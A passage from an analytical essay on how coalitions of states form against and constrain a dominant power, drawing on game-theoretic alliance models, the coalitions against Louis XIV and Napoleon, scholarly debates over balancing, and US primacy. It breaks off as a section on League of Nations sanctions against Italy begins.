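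Distrust also changes how allies share the burden. In one of Niou and Zeigler's examples, the allies hold 46% and 29% of all resources. With complete trust, the stronger ally spends about 37% of what it has and the weaker only about 1%. With an even chance of collapse, the stronger spends 35% and the weaker 45%. The economist Mancur Olson had observed that small members of a group tend to exploit the large ones by leaving the burden to them. Niou and Zeigler show that this can reverse, but only when distrust is fairly high, and the richer ally still contributes more in absolute terms.

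Niou and Zeigler conclude that distrust always improves the alliance's chance of prevailing. That is true of the allies' combined strength, but they may no longer be allies by the time their opponent is defeated. In the example of three equal states with an even chance of collapse, half of the third state's defeats come in a war of all against all, where one former ally takes everything that remains. The chance that the allies stay together and win falls from 44% to 28%. Niou and Zeigler acknowledge this trade-off between strength and stability, which matters especially for a coalition that wants to enforce a rule, because a former member may take the place of the aggressor it defeats.

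In the same model, weak states have a reason to balance even alongside rivals. A state with 30% of all resources can ally with another 30% state, at a 50% risk that the alliance collapses, or with a 40% state, at a 25% risk. It does better with its equal, because a larger partner is more dangerous if it turns on its ally. It prefers the larger state when that alliance has only a 5% chance of collapse and the other is almost certain to fail. Niou and Zeigler summarise this as bandwagoning with friends and balancing with enemies.

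They cite Zeigler's 2016 study of civil wars as support. In that study, roughly 75% of alliances between rebel groups were between groups that had fought each other or were ideologically opposed, and civil war was more likely to return after such alliances. This fits the claim that rivals often combine and later fall out, but it does not show that their distrust made them fight harder while they were allied.

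## How were Louis XIV and Napoleon stopped, and were they stronger than their opponents?

For much of the time between 1672 and 1815, France was the strongest state in western Europe, and its neighbours usually fought it in coalitions. Under Louis XIV and again under Napoleon, it came close enough to dominating the continent that many scholars call it a would-be *hegemon* (a state strong enough to dominate the others in its system). Coalitions stopped France both times, but most fell apart before achieving their aims, usually when one member signed a *separate peace*, a treaty that ended the war for that member while its allies were still fighting.

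### Was France stronger than its enemies?

Historians' figures allow a rough comparison of the armies. The figures for the wars of Louis XIV come from *Approximate Size of European Armies, 1475-1705*, a table that follows Geoffrey Parker, and those for the later wars come from Schneid, in *The French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars*.

| Year | French army | Some of France's opponents |
|---|---|---|
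| 1675 | 120,000 | Dutch 110,000, Spanish 70,000 |
| 1705 | 400,000 | Dutch 100,000, English 87,000 |
| 1789 (before the war) | 156,000 | Austrian 497,000, Prussian 195,000 |
| 1793 | 750,000 | Austrian and Prussian, at most as in 1789 |

The Austrian and Prussian figures are the most those states could field in wartime. The table leaves out other opponents, notably Austria and the German princes in 1675 and 1705, and Britain, Spain and the Netherlands in 1793.

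In 1675 France had a larger army than the Dutch or the Spanish, but a smaller one than both together. Other counts put France higher. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, puts the French army at 279,000 men in the Dutch War of 1672–78, but that is an official figure, and such figures included soldiers who existed only on paper. Rowlands (2010), in *General introduction*, estimates that in 1693 the French army had about 320,000 real soldiers, compared with more than 400,000 on paper. If the shortfall was similar in the Dutch War, Louis had about 220,000 men, more than the Dutch and Spanish combined. But he was also fighting the Holy Roman Emperor, who ruled Austria and headed a loose union of German states, so it is unclear whether Louis outnumbered the whole willing coalition.

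In the Nine Years' War (1688–97), Louis XIV's army of 1693 was the largest Europe had ever seen, but according to Weapons and Warfare, France's enemies together came to match and surpass its 340,000 soldiers. In the War of the Spanish Succession (1701–14), the French army was more than twice as large as the Dutch and English armies combined. Austria, the German princes and the smaller allies would have had to supply another 213,000 men to equal it.

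In 1789, Austria and Prussia could together field more than four times as many soldiers as France. After the revolutionary government began a national draft in August 1793, France had more soldiers than the two combined at full strength. But it struggled to supply so many, and by 1795 its army had shrunk to 400,000. France had meanwhile gone to war with almost every state in Europe except Russia, so it could match its two largest opponents on land but probably not all of them together.

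Napoleon took power in 1799 and added the armies of defeated states to his own, which makes it harder to compare his strength with that of his opponents. By 1807 only Britain, Portugal, Sweden and the Ottoman Empire stood outside his system, and when he invaded Russia in 1812, Austria and Prussia fought on his side. For a few years he may have commanded more than half of the continent's soldiers, but some of them belonged to allies who could change sides, whereas a predominant state in the balance-of-power models owns its strength. When an ally with 30,000 men changes sides, the balance shifts by 60,000, because the target loses those men and its enemies gain them.

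### How Louis XIV divided his enemies

Separate peaces could also hurt France. Louis attacked the Dutch Republic in 1672 together with England and two German prince-bishops, and the Dutch survived partly by flooding their own land. England made a separate peace in 1674. By then the emperor and Spain had joined the Dutch in a coalition against Louis, whose only ally was Sweden.

Louis XIV broke the coalition against him at Nijmegen in 1678 by giving the Dutch what they most wanted, the return of the fortress of Maastricht and lower French tariffs on their goods. The Dutch signed in August and kept all their territory, but the allies who had come to help them lost land. Spain signed weeks later and gave up the province of Franche-Comté, and the emperor followed early in 1679. Brandenburg, a German state that had conquered land from Sweden, then had to hand almost all of it back.

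In the 1680s Louis seized fortresses along his eastern frontier. Thompson (2013), in a history of the alliances against Louis, reports recent research that finds his aims there largely defensive, but his neighbours feared something worse. The emperor, Leopold I, accepted the seizures for a time because an Ottoman army had reached Vienna in 1683. In 1688 Louis invaded the Rhineland, hoping that the Ottoman war would keep Leopold busy. His troops devastated Heidelberg, Mannheim and other cities, which brought his opponents together in the Grand Alliance. The Dutch and Leopold signed it in May 1689, and William III, the Dutch leader who had just become king of England, added his kingdoms in September.

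Every member wanted something in return for its support. Leopold wanted backing for his family's claim to the Spanish throne, and Savoy, a duchy between France and Italy, wanted its lost territory back. Duke Ernest Augustus of Hanover wanted to become an elector, one of the few princes with a vote in choosing the emperor. He hired out regiments to the allies, listened to French offers to keep him neutral, and withdrew some of his troops in 1691 when Leopold conceded too little. He got the title in 1692 and then formally joined the alliance. His brother, who had stayed loyal to William, got less. Thompson thinks that money alone could not have held the alliance together, since members also wanted land or higher rank. But rewarding waverers more than loyal members gives the loyal ones a reason to waver too.

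Louis at first refused to give up any of his gains, but in the 1696 Treaty of Turin he returned one fortress to Savoy and abandoned another, and the duke left the war. The Spanish and Austrian troops in Italy could not hold out without him and agreed to a truce, which let Louis send his soldiers elsewhere. William then made his own bargain with Louis, who recognised him as king. Leopold relied on English and Dutch money and men, so he had little choice but to sign as well. The entire war ended a little more than a year after Savoy, a minor power, left it. In the participation condition, b > c + r, each exit lowers b for the remaining members, because their efforts are less likely to succeed, and raises r, because the target can use more of its strength against them.

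In the peace of Ryswick in 1697, Louis gave up Luxembourg, Lorraine and several Rhine fortresses but kept Strasbourg. Three years later the childless king of Spain died and left his empire to Louis's grandson Philip. The allies formed a new Grand Alliance in 1701 to divide the inheritance and keep the French and Spanish crowns apart. Portugal agreed to join only if they promised to remove Philip from Spain altogether, and this became a war aim of the whole coalition. Thompson judges that the alliance had largely achieved its original aims by 1708. Defeats had forced Louis to negotiate, but the war went on because he would not help to drive out his own grandson.

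The allies were fighting to put Leopold's younger son Charles on the Spanish throne. In April 1711 Charles's elder brother died, and Charles inherited Austria. An allied victory would now have united Austria and Spain, so his partners had the same reason to stop as D did in the balance-of-power model when it refused to help A pass half of all resources. British voters had also elected a government that promised peace. The treaty of 1701 forbade members to negotiate separately, but Britain reached an outline agreement with France in October 1711 and stopped its subsidies the next year. The remaining allies lost a battle at Denain that July. Britain and the Dutch made peace at Utrecht in 1713 and Charles did so in 1714, with Philip still king of Spain.

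The Tories, who had made the peace in which Britain deserted its allies, eventually suffered for it. One of those allies, the elector of Hanover, inherited the British throne in 1714 as George I, and his distrust of the Tories helped to keep them out of power for a long time. But nobody could have counted on such an unusual penalty when the alliance needed it.

Dylan Motin argues in *How Louis XIV Survived His Hegemonic Bid* (2025) that Louis fared so much better than Napoleon because of how he ended his wars. As Motin summarises the argument in Meer's *What Louis XIV can teach today's policymakers*, Louis made large concessions while he was still relatively strong, and so ended his wars before his enemies had become irrevocably united. The treaties of Nijmegen and Turin fit this well. In both, Louis gave something to the coalition member that was easiest to satisfy, and the others had to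 settle.

The War of the Spanish Succession fits less well, because Louis negotiated in 1709 after serious defeats, and the coalition split two years later over a death in Vienna and a British election that he had not caused. His concessions ended particular wars, but the opposition returned in 1689 and 1701. His survival is a modest measure of success, because the coalitions still contained him. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Louis XIV to Napoleon*, which describes a book by the historian Jeremy Black, notes that France appeared to be a waning power when Louis died in 1715.

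### Why the early coalitions against revolutionary France failed

Historians usually count seven coalitions against France between 1792 and 1815.

| Coalition | Main members | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| First, 1792–97 | Austria, Prussia, Britain, Spain, the Netherlands | Prussia and Spain made peace at Basel in 1795, Austria at Campo Formio in 1797 |
| Second, 1798–1802 | Britain, Austria, Russia, Ottoman Empire | Russia withdrew in 1799, Austria made peace in 1801 and Britain in 1802 |
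| Third, 1805 | Britain, Austria, Russia, Sweden, Naples | Austria made peace after Napoleon's victories at Ulm and Austerlitz |
| Fourth, 1806–07 | Britain, Prussia, Russia, Sweden | Prussia and Russia made peace at Tilsit |
| Fifth, 1809 | Austria, Britain | Austria made peace after losing at Wagram |
| Sixth, 1813–14 | Russia, Prussia, Austria, Britain, Sweden | Napoleon abdicated |
| Seventh, 1815 | Britain, Prussia, Austria, Russia | Napoleon lost at Waterloo and abdicated again |

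The First Coalition broke in 1795 because its members had other concerns. A French army had occupied Catalonia, and Prussia wanted its forces in the east, where Russia was expanding into what remained of Poland. A new and more moderate French government, wanting fewer enemies, negotiated with both Prussia and Spain. Austria and Prussia could then in principle raise 692,000 men against France's 400,000. By the condition given earlier, s > f(1 − s), France could defeat them if they used less than 58% of that strength. Prussia's departure removed more than a quarter of their combined strength.

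France moved troops from the quiet fronts to the Rhine and Italy. Napoleon, then a young general, won the Italian campaign of 1796 and advanced the next spring to within 120 miles of Vienna. Under the treaty of Campo Formio, Austria gave up its Italian lands, accepted the French annexation of Belgium, and received territory that included Venice. The Venetian Republic, which had been independent for centuries, disappeared. In the balance-of-power model, larger states can safely divide a state that no winning coalition needs, and Austria and France did this to Venice after fighting each other.

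In 1805 both Napoleon and his enemies tried to recruit Prussia, which stayed neutral and then allied with France in February 1806. Eight months later, with Austria already beaten and Russia's army far away, Napoleon crushed the Prussians at Jena and Auerstedt. He defeated the Russians at Friedland in June 1807, and Tsar Alexander I made peace and allied with him at Tilsit. Napoleon had fought the three eastern powers largely one at a time, which is the danger that Lanchester's law describes. Niou and Ordeshook assume that states foresee when they will be the next victim, but Prussia either did not foresee it in 1805 or hoped that neutrality would be safer.

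Geography also kept the coalition from combining its strength. In *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, the political scientist Daniel Whiteneck (2001) points out that Britain could not land an army large enough to face the French on its own. Russia lay at the other end of Europe, and the smaller states between it and France were wary of letting its troops through. France, in the centre, could move its forces quickly between fronts. So the coalition's advantage in ships, money and industry, which Whiteneck considers decisive on paper, did not reach the battlefield in time.

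### Did states balance against Napoleon or accommodate him?

The historian Paul Schroeder disputed the idea that states naturally unite against a would-be hegemon. In his 1994 work, he found that European governments sided with Napoleon, hid from the conflict, or tried to rise above it through a wider agreement. Building on this in 1996, Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo argued that France threatened everyone and that its opponents had the resources to stop it but did not balance against it until after its defeat in Russia in 1812. Napoleon's victories made his threats believable, and he offered rewards to states that stayed out. A frightened government could therefore do better by settling with him than by joining an uncertain alliance.

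Whiteneck replies to them in the *Review of International Studies*, arguing that most of these governments did not choose to side with Napoleon, since they signed treaties with him only after he had beaten them. He lists ten occasions when states left the British side, seven of them after military losses or occupation. By his count, between 1792 and 1815 Britain was at war with France for 22 years, Russia for 13½, Austria for 13 and Prussia for 8. A state that accepts defeat and fights again as soon as it can behaves very differently from one that joins the stronger side for gain.

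He also recasts Rosecrance and Lo's argument as a game in which a threatened state decides whether to join the coalition and France decides whether to reward or threaten it. Each side ranks the four outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The table gives the threatened state's rankings.

| | France rewards it | France threatens it |
|---|---|---|
| **Without British leadership** | | |
| It joins | 4 | 1 |
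| It stays out | 3 | 2 |
| **With British leadership** | | |
| It joins | 2 | 4 |
| It stays out | 3 | 1 |

France does better by threatening, whatever the other state does, so only the right-hand column matters. Without British leadership, the other state does better by staying out (2 against 1). If Britain supplies money, weapons and troops, joining is better (4 against 1). But Whiteneck chose these rankings himself, so the game makes his view clear but is not evidence for it. The historical evidence is mixed. British money helped bring Austria into the war in 1805 but did not bring in Prussia.

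He also makes historical errors that help his case. He has Prussia declare war on France alongside Austria in 1809, but Schneid records that Austria asked for Prussian support and did not get it. He also has Prussia leaving the First Coalition in 1793 after military losses, when it left in 1795 with its attention on Poland. Several other governments gained by working with France. Spain became its ally in 1796 because, Schneid explains, its chief minister saw a chance to recover power overseas at Britain's expense. Bavaria fought for Napoleon in 1805 and received the Tyrol and the rank of kingdom. When Austria attacked Napoleon in 1809, Russia sent an army into Austrian territory on Napoleon's side.

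Both accounts are therefore partly right, about different states at different times. Austria mostly resisted until it was beaten. Prussia and Spain accommodated France when that looked profitable, and later fought it. The dispute matters for a coalition because a state beaten into submission will rejoin if the target weakens, while a state that is profiting may have to be offered more than it gains from the target. In 1813, after the disaster in Russia, Napoleon lost partners of both kinds.

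### What held the last coalition together

Napoleon lost most of his invading army in Russia in 1812. This weakened him and made opposing him less dangerous, so r fell for every potential member of the coalition. Prussia changed sides early in 1813 and Austria that summer. His German allies either joined the coalition or withdrew their troops, especially after the allies defeated him at Leipzig in October. His sister and brother-in-law, who ruled Naples, deserted him in 1814.

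By Whiteneck's figures, Britain paid its allies £9.5 million in subsidies between 1793 and 1802 and £23.25 million between 1803 and 1812, yet the Second to Fifth Coalitions collapsed. Subsidies lower c, the direct cost of fighting, but they cannot make an ally's army win. They were still necessary, since the alliance against Louis XIV fell apart quickly when Britain stopped paying in 1712.

Schneid gives more weight to how the allies organised the war. They agreed to defeat Napoleon first and settle their territorial claims later, whereas earlier coalitions had quarrelled over the gains before winning them. They also mixed their forces and put them under a unified command, so an ally could no longer simply march its army home and leave the others exposed, as Russia had done in 1799.

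The allies still came close to splitting. In November 1813 the Austrian minister Metternich wanted to offer Napoleon peace with reduced borders. The other allies rejected his plan, and Napoleon did not respond to peace overtures anyway. A quick concession like those Motin credits to Louis might have detached Austria. Because Napoleon held out for more, the allies' remaining disagreements were mostly about how to defeat him.

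The allies invaded France and in March 1814 signed the Treaty of Chaumont. Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, prints the text. Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field, 600,000 in all, and not to negotiate or make peace without the others' consent. Britain would pay £5 million for 1814, in monthly instalments divided equally among the other three. That was more than half of what Britain had spent on subsidies in the decade to 1802. Each power could send officers to the others' armies to report home on operations, which made it harder for an ally to hold back unnoticed.

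The treaty also covered the years after the war. If France attacked one of the four, each of the others would send 60,000 men within two months. Britain could instead pay £20 a year for each missing infantryman and £30 for each cavalryman, or £1.3 million for a full force. This twenty-year promise lowered r, because a member that had helped defeat France would not have to face French revenge alone.

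Chaumont deserves only limited credit for Napoleon's defeat in 1814. The allies had already driven him out of Germany, and he abdicated about five weeks after the date on the treaty. Its ban on separate peace repeated a promise that Britain had broken a century earlier, and the new promise was easier to keep because victory was near. The treaty was more useful in March 1815, when Napoleon escaped from exile and returned to Paris. The four powers renewed it almost at once, before any of them had time to bargain with him.

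### Were they enforcing a rule?

William III's supporters claimed to be saving Europe from "universal monarchy", the rule of one king over all. At Chaumont, the four powers allied against Napoleon promised to restore "a just balance of power" and secure the rights and liberties of all nations. Thompson finds that such appeals helped win support, but that practical interests often overrode them, above all when making peace.

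Poland is the clearest evidence against a general rule. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided part of it among themselves in 1772 and took the rest while the First Coalition was fighting French expansion. Coalitions also coerced weaker states. Early in the War of the Spanish Succession, two small German states that hesitated to support the emperor faced large Hanoverian and Prussian forces at their borders and requests to hire their regiments. In 1792 Austria and Prussia compelled other German princes to fight. Whiteneck argues that states had positive reasons to follow Britain, since its trading partners had grown rich under tariff-cutting agreements that France later disrupted. But even on his account, they were defending an order that benefited them.

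The Treaty of Chaumont's defence clauses had the same limit. They applied only to an attack by France. If Russia had attacked Austria, the treaty would not have obliged Britain to do anything.

Even so, the opposition to France depended on how France behaved. Once Louis had given up enough in 1697 and 1713, the allies stopped fighting. Schneid thinks the powers would have accepted a France within its "natural frontiers" and were concerned that French domination threatened the survival of their own dynasties. So France could end the war by accepting limits, which gave it a reason to accept them. Providing such a reason is an important part of what a rule does, although these limits depended on what the other powers would accept and protected smaller states only when this suited those powers.

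The peace terms also treated Napoleon, rather than France, as the offender. In 1814 the allies agreed to withdraw from French territory as it had stood on 1 January 1792, ended their requisitions and returned prisoners without ransom. They attributed their generosity to France's new government, the restored monarchy. The allies treated even Napoleon mildly, and he was back in Paris within a year. Under the terms printed in Napoleon & Empire's *Treaty of Fontainebleau, April 11, 1814*, he kept his title and received the island of Elba as a separate principality for life.

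After Waterloo the allies imposed harsher terms. They reduced France to its borders of 1789, made it pay a large sum and, according to Wikipedia's article on the treaty, stationed 150,000 soldiers in its eastern districts for up to five years. The soldiers protected France's neighbours against another revolution and guaranteed that France would pay. The allies sent Napoleon to Saint Helena, a remote island in the Atlantic, this time as a prisoner.

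But the allies did not break France up. They ended the occupation early, in 1818, and let France join the four powers that had formed an alliance to watch it. The prospect of an early end to the occupation had given the French government a reason to behave as the allies wished. Macmillan's *Taking Measure*, a textbook exercise on national power, shows France at a low point after the wars and recovering over the next fifteen years.

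The powers continued to act together, but Schneid observes that they turned from containing France to collective security against revolution. In 1823, with the approval of Austria, Prussia and Russia, a French army invaded Spain to overthrow a liberal government and restore the king's full powers. The coalition had formed to restrain France, but eight years after Waterloo France was enforcing the coalition's rules on a weaker neighbour.

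## How often do coalitions form against the strongest power?

Coalitions stopped France twice, and scholars long assumed that other systems of states worked the same way. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) quotes Kenneth Waltz, the best-known modern theorist of the balance of power, as writing that "hegemony leads to balance" and had done so "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". Researchers have tested that claim by tracing alliances over five centuries and by examining systems outside modern Europe. Their results depend largely on where they looked and what they counted.

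### Armies provoke coalitions more than navies do

The political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson studied the alliances of the great powers, the few strongest states of each period, since the late fifteenth century. In 2005 they reported that great powers had generally balanced against hegemonic threats in Europe (Levy 2022, *Research Summary*). In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), they explain that great powers systematically opposed land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but did not systematically oppose weaker leading land powers.

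Being the strongest state was therefore not enough to provoke a coalition. The European pattern suggests that f, the fraction of the others' strength that a target faces, tended to rise with the target's share of resources, because more states joined in as the danger grew. But not every coalition that formed succeeded. The Second Coalition against France fell apart, unlike the Sixth.

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that coalitions formed much less often against the leading sea power than against land powers in Europe. Coalitions against the leading sea power became even rarer, and smaller, when power in the global system became more concentrated. Great powers allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger groups.

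A blog post, *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010), reprints their explanation. Large armies can cross a border, seize land and replace a government, whereas sea powers have smaller armies and mostly want markets. The Netherlands in the seventeenth century, Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth and the United States today were also the leading economies of their time. Other great powers could resent poor terms of trade with such a state without fearing conquest. An alliance with it could also bring them protection against a dangerous neighbour or a share of the spoils of war.

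These two patterns overlap. When Austria, Prussia and Russia fought Napoleon in 1813 with British money, they were both balancing against the leading land power and allying with the leading sea power. So some alliances with the leading sea power may show only that a land power was more threatening, not that the sea power was unthreatening.

Sea powers may also work to keep coalitions from forming. Frendem (2016), in *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems*, argues that a state separated from the others by water is in danger mainly if the continental powers combine, since one alone usually cannot afford both a large army and a large navy. The sea power therefore promises support to some of them and threatens others with hostility, a strategy he calls "divide and deter". On this account, the leading sea power faces little opposition partly because it has kept coalitions from forming.

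Levy and Thompson mainly describe threats to other great powers. They note that sea powers generally did not infringe on the territory of leading states in more developed regions. But Britain conquered much of India and Africa, and no great-power coalition formed to stop it. A strong state can therefore coerce many weak ones without provoking the states that could punish it.

### Why the same history supports both sides

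Schroeder's doubts about balancing against Napoleon were part of a wider argument about 300 years of European politics, which he made in a 1994 article. *History vs. Neo-realism* (Elman, Elman and Schroeder, 1995) sets out the dispute that followed. Schroeder's examples include the Dutch, who negotiated with France for part of the Spanish Netherlands instead of opposing French expansion, and William III, who agreed with Louis XIV to divide the Spanish inheritance. After Peter the Great of Russia defeated Sweden's army, smaller powers joined him, mainly to get a share of the Swedish empire. During a crisis in the German empire in 1785, some of the smallest states could not stop Prussia or Austria by force, so they appealed to international law and tried to form a union of their own.

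Colin and Miriam Elman defended realism but accepted Schroeder's main finding that, taken together, states do not usually balance, and called it important. They argued that it counts only against Waltz's version of realism. Hiding from a stronger state, or joining it for a reward, can be a sensible way for a state to protect itself. Robert Gilpin, another realist, had argued that long periods of domination are normal because weaker states expect any challenge to fail.

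Fiammenghi, in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011), objects to the Elmans' defence on the grounds that if realism predicts both balancing and prolonged domination, no evidence can count against it. Both sides accept that many states stay out or join the stronger side, and that finding matters more than the name of the theory for whether a coalition can discipline a stronger agent.

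Fiammenghi also helps to explain how Schroeder's view and Levy and Thompson's can both be right. He distinguishes balancing, as something each state does, from balance as a result. Suppose a would-be hegemon threatens five other great powers, and two of them ally and stop it while three hide. Only 40% of the threatened states balanced, yet a coalition formed and the bid for hegemony failed. A coalition can be strong enough to succeed without including most of the threatened states.

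Frendem argues that some states stay out because they must also guard against hostile neighbours. If a state uses its army against a would-be hegemon, it has less left to defend itself against those neighbours, which may ally with the would-be hegemon. Joining the would-be hegemon protects the state from its neighbours but makes hegemony more likely. He expects a state to balance against the would-be hegemon when the neighbours are the smaller danger, to bandwagon with it when they are the larger one, and to mix the two strategies when both dangers are serious.

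Hostile neighbours increase r, the expected loss from retaliation in the participation condition, because they may attack on the target's behalf. Frendem reports that European cases from 1683 to 1913 support the theory well, but he tested it only on Europe, where none of the bids for hegemony lasted.

### Systems that ended in domination

Kaufman and colleagues present eight case studies of premodern and non-European systems in their book, including Assyria from 900 to 600 BC, ancient India, China before its unification, and the rise of Rome. They ask whether one state came to dominate each system and whether the others tried to prevent it. They define hegemony as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy, and they call a system hierarchical when a single state dominates most of it politically and militarily.

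They write that the outcome in their cases "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". Persia's failure to conquer Greece is a partial exception, and Little found that the sea was an important barrier there. The eight cases are not all independent, since two of the chapters concern Rome. All nine contributors to the book also wrote a joint journal article on the same question, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007).

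The book gives several reasons why resistance fails.

| Obstacle | How it helps the strongest state |
|---|---|
| Free riding | Every state benefits from resistance whether or not it takes part, so each leaves the cost to others |
| Uncertainty | States may not recognise in time which rival threatens them all |
| Several contenders | Weakening one would-be hegemon can clear the way for another |
| Divide and conquer | The strongest state rewards potential opponents for staying out, or bribes their officials |
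| Blocked reform | Groups that would lose from a stronger government stop rivals from copying the leader's methods |
| Profitable conquest | Good administration and communications turn each conquest into strength for the next one |

In China's Warring States period, seven large states competed until Qin conquered the last of its six rivals in 221 BC. Qin had reorganised its government and army for war in the fourth century BC. Its rivals formed alliances against it more than once, but these did not last, and Qi, the last to fall, stood aside while Qin destroyed the other five. Victoria Hui emphasises that an expanding state can exploit its opponents' reluctance to act together by offering some of them a reason to stay out. Louis XIV did the same at Nijmegen, but Qin could also absorb the states it defeated, so it was stronger each time it faced the remaining ones.

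Rome rose partly because other states balanced against a different power. Around 201 BC, Philip V of Macedon threatened several Greek states, and Rhodes and Pergamon asked Rome to help against him. Rome defeated him, and about fifty years later it controlled Greece. Kaufman and colleagues explain that such a choice can look reasonable at the time because a distant state seems less dangerous than a slightly weaker one next door, so the neighbours help the distant state defeat its strongest rival. Niou and Zeigler's model of distrustful allies includes the same danger, but in the model a partner can turn on its ally during the war, whereas Rome did so gradually afterwards.

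Domination can also end, as Assyria's did. Assyria held much of the Middle East in the seventh century BC, but the Babylonians and the Medes destroyed its capital, Nineveh, in 612 BC. Babylon then took over much of the Assyrian empire, so the other peoples of the region still faced a dominant state.

Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, argue instead that the European and international systems have almost never had a hegemon, because no state has been able to order them to suit itself for an extended period at the expense of the other major powers. They are criticizing power transition theory, which expects wars when a rising state overtakes a dominant one, and they do not discuss Qin or Assyria as evidence against the book. But their standard for hegemony is stricter than control over some neighbours' foreign policy, which a state could have across most of a region while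 its strongest rivals remained free. How often domination appears in the historical record therefore depends partly on how much control the definition requires.

### Why Europe is a misleading sample

Scholars built balance-of-power theory mostly from modern European history. Levy calls it a puzzle that balancing blocked hegemony in Europe while hegemons emerged in other continental systems, including Warring States China. Someone who studies only Europe will tend to overestimate how well balancing works.

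This effect can be strong. Suppose sixteen separate systems of states each have an even chance every century of being permanently conquered by one of their members. After four centuries, only one system on average would still have independent states. Its historians would see that every would-be conqueror had failed, and they may conclude that balancing is reliable, even though it had only an even chance of working each century.

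Europe may also have had real advantages. Kaufman and colleagues cite the historian Ludwig Dehio, who pointed out that new powers on Europe's edge, above all Russia and the United States, kept entering the contest against the strongest state at its centre. Other scholars they discuss stress that Europeans came to regard a balance as good in itself, or that people attached to a local identity resist foreign rule harder. If these advantages explain the European record, a coalition elsewhere can count on the same result only if it has them too. A coalition that already includes everyone, for example, has no outside powers left to join it.

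The opposite bias can affect the ancient cases. Assyria, Rome and Qin are famous because they won, while systems that stayed divided left fewer monuments and records. Kaufman and colleagues therefore also compared their claims with a larger database covering most of known international history. Any such database still depends on which peoples kept written records and where researchers draw the borders of a system.

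### The United States after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left the United States far stronger than any other state. Waltz and the political scientist Christopher Layne predicted that new great powers would soon rise to counter it. In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), Layne admits that "these predictions were wrong". He gives three main reasons. The second-rank powers had incentives to align with the United States as well as to oppose it. Russia, China, Germany and Japan, the likeliest opponents, all had internal problems. And balancing against an established hegemon is harder than stopping one that is still rising.

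William Wohlforth, later joined by Stephen Brooks, explained the lack of opposition by arguing that once the strongest state's lead passes a certain threshold, the cost of building a counterweight becomes prohibitive. Wohlforth adds that an alliance does not change how power is distributed among states, because each ally keeps control of its own forces. The threshold can lie well below half of all resources. The United States had about a quarter of the world's economic output. A state with a quarter of all resources can defeat all the others if they use less than a third of their combined strength, and Wohlforth claims they would be unlikely to use even a third.

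Fiammenghi combines this idea with the older theory in a "security curve". A weak state becomes safer as it grows, because it can attract allies and deter rivals. Further growth makes it less safe, because allies desert it and opponents mobilise. If it grows so strong that no group can defeat it, the others have to side with it and its safety rises again. Europe's would-be hegemons never got past the dangerous middle stage, while Qin did. The curve describes a tendency, and a growing state cannot easily tell how far away the next stage is.

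Other states may have left the United States unopposed because they could not oppose it, or because they saw no need to. American restraint made no difference to the country's safety in the first case, but in the second a change in American conduct could lead them to form a coalition. Layne rejects both explanations as grounds for lasting confidence. He doubts that others see American power as harmless, and he argues that an expansionist American policy makes it more threatening. He also notes that a hegemon does not always get its way. When he wrote, the United States had not suppressed the insurgency in Iraq or stopped the North Korean and Iranian nuclear programmes.

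Layne and others looked for quieter forms of opposition. *Soft balancing* means using diplomacy, international institutions and law to constrain a hegemon and make its actions look illegitimate. The usual example is opposition in the Security Council to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, though it did not prevent the war. *Economic prebalancing* means catching up in wealth and technology before arming. Layne thought China was doing this, and that its talk of a "peaceful rise" showed fear that the United States might act before China was ready. He added *leash-slipping*, in which states build up their armed forces to gain an independent foreign policy, without expecting the hegemon to attack them.

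According to Kaufman and colleagues, Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander objected that soft balancing is just diplomatic friction under a new name. This is a strong objection to the claim that states were trying to overturn American primacy. But soft measures may still matter to a norm, because they are easy for states to take and can mark an act as wrong. They can only do this if states don't use them against almost everything the hegemon does.

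Layne argues that balances eventually form but concedes that his theory cannot predict how long this will take. This weakens his defence of the theory, because he can always explain the absence of a coalition as a delay. He suggests that China's rise may be the delayed response he expected, but China might have grown richer even if the United States had not been dominant.

The distinction between land and sea powers still shapes the debate. *By Land or by Sea* (2025) presents today's world order as a maritime one, in which about 90% of traded goods by weight travel by sea. It argues that no single state can keep the seas open, but a coalition of coastal states can make them safe. Levy and Thompson's reasoning implies that China, a land power with fourteen neighbours, should meet more resistance than the United States. Consistent with this, Japan, Australia and the Philippines have tightened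 their military ties with Washington. But Russia, which has a long border with China, has moved closer to Beijing. Frendem's argument may explain why, since a government that sees its main enemies elsewhere may accept the rise of a strong neighbour.

The American demand for Greenland in January 2026 challenged the other half of this reasoning. Sea powers are supposed to escape balancing because they leave other developed states' territory alone, but the United States, the leading sea power, wanted territory that belonged to its ally Denmark. European governments did not seek a military alliance against the United States, though the dispute ended too soon to show what effect a longer one would have had. Many of those governments also relied on American protection against Russia. For them, r in the participation condition included the possible loss of their strongest ally, which the United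 States could impose without using force.

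## What happens when a great power breaks a rule and other states impose sanctions?

States that will not fight a great power may still refuse to trade with it. Economic sanctions cost less than war, so more states can join, and they can respond to one act without opposing everything the target does. But sanctions have seldom made a great power reverse course. The objecting states may be unable to hurt the target enough, unwilling to try, or blocked by law. The table sorts four cases by cause of failure, with rough comparisons of economic size.

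| Rule-breaker | Economies of those who objected | What they did | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 1935–36 | Britain and France alone had about three times Italy's output | Partial trade sanctions | Unwilling to use their strongest measures |
| United States, 1984–86 | Nicaragua had less than a thousandth of American output | A court case | Legally blocked, with other states unwilling |
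| Russia, since 2014 | About thirty times Russia's | Light sanctions at first, severe ones from 2022 | Unwilling in 2014, later unable to cut Russia off from other customers |
| United States and China, 2025–26 | The EU's economy is about two-thirds of the American one and similar to the Chinese | Mostly negotiation | Unwilling |

### Italy in Ethiopia

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. Both countries were members of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations. Article 16 of the League's Covenant required members to cut off trade with any member that went to war in breach of the Covenant, and within days fifty members agreed that Italy had done so.

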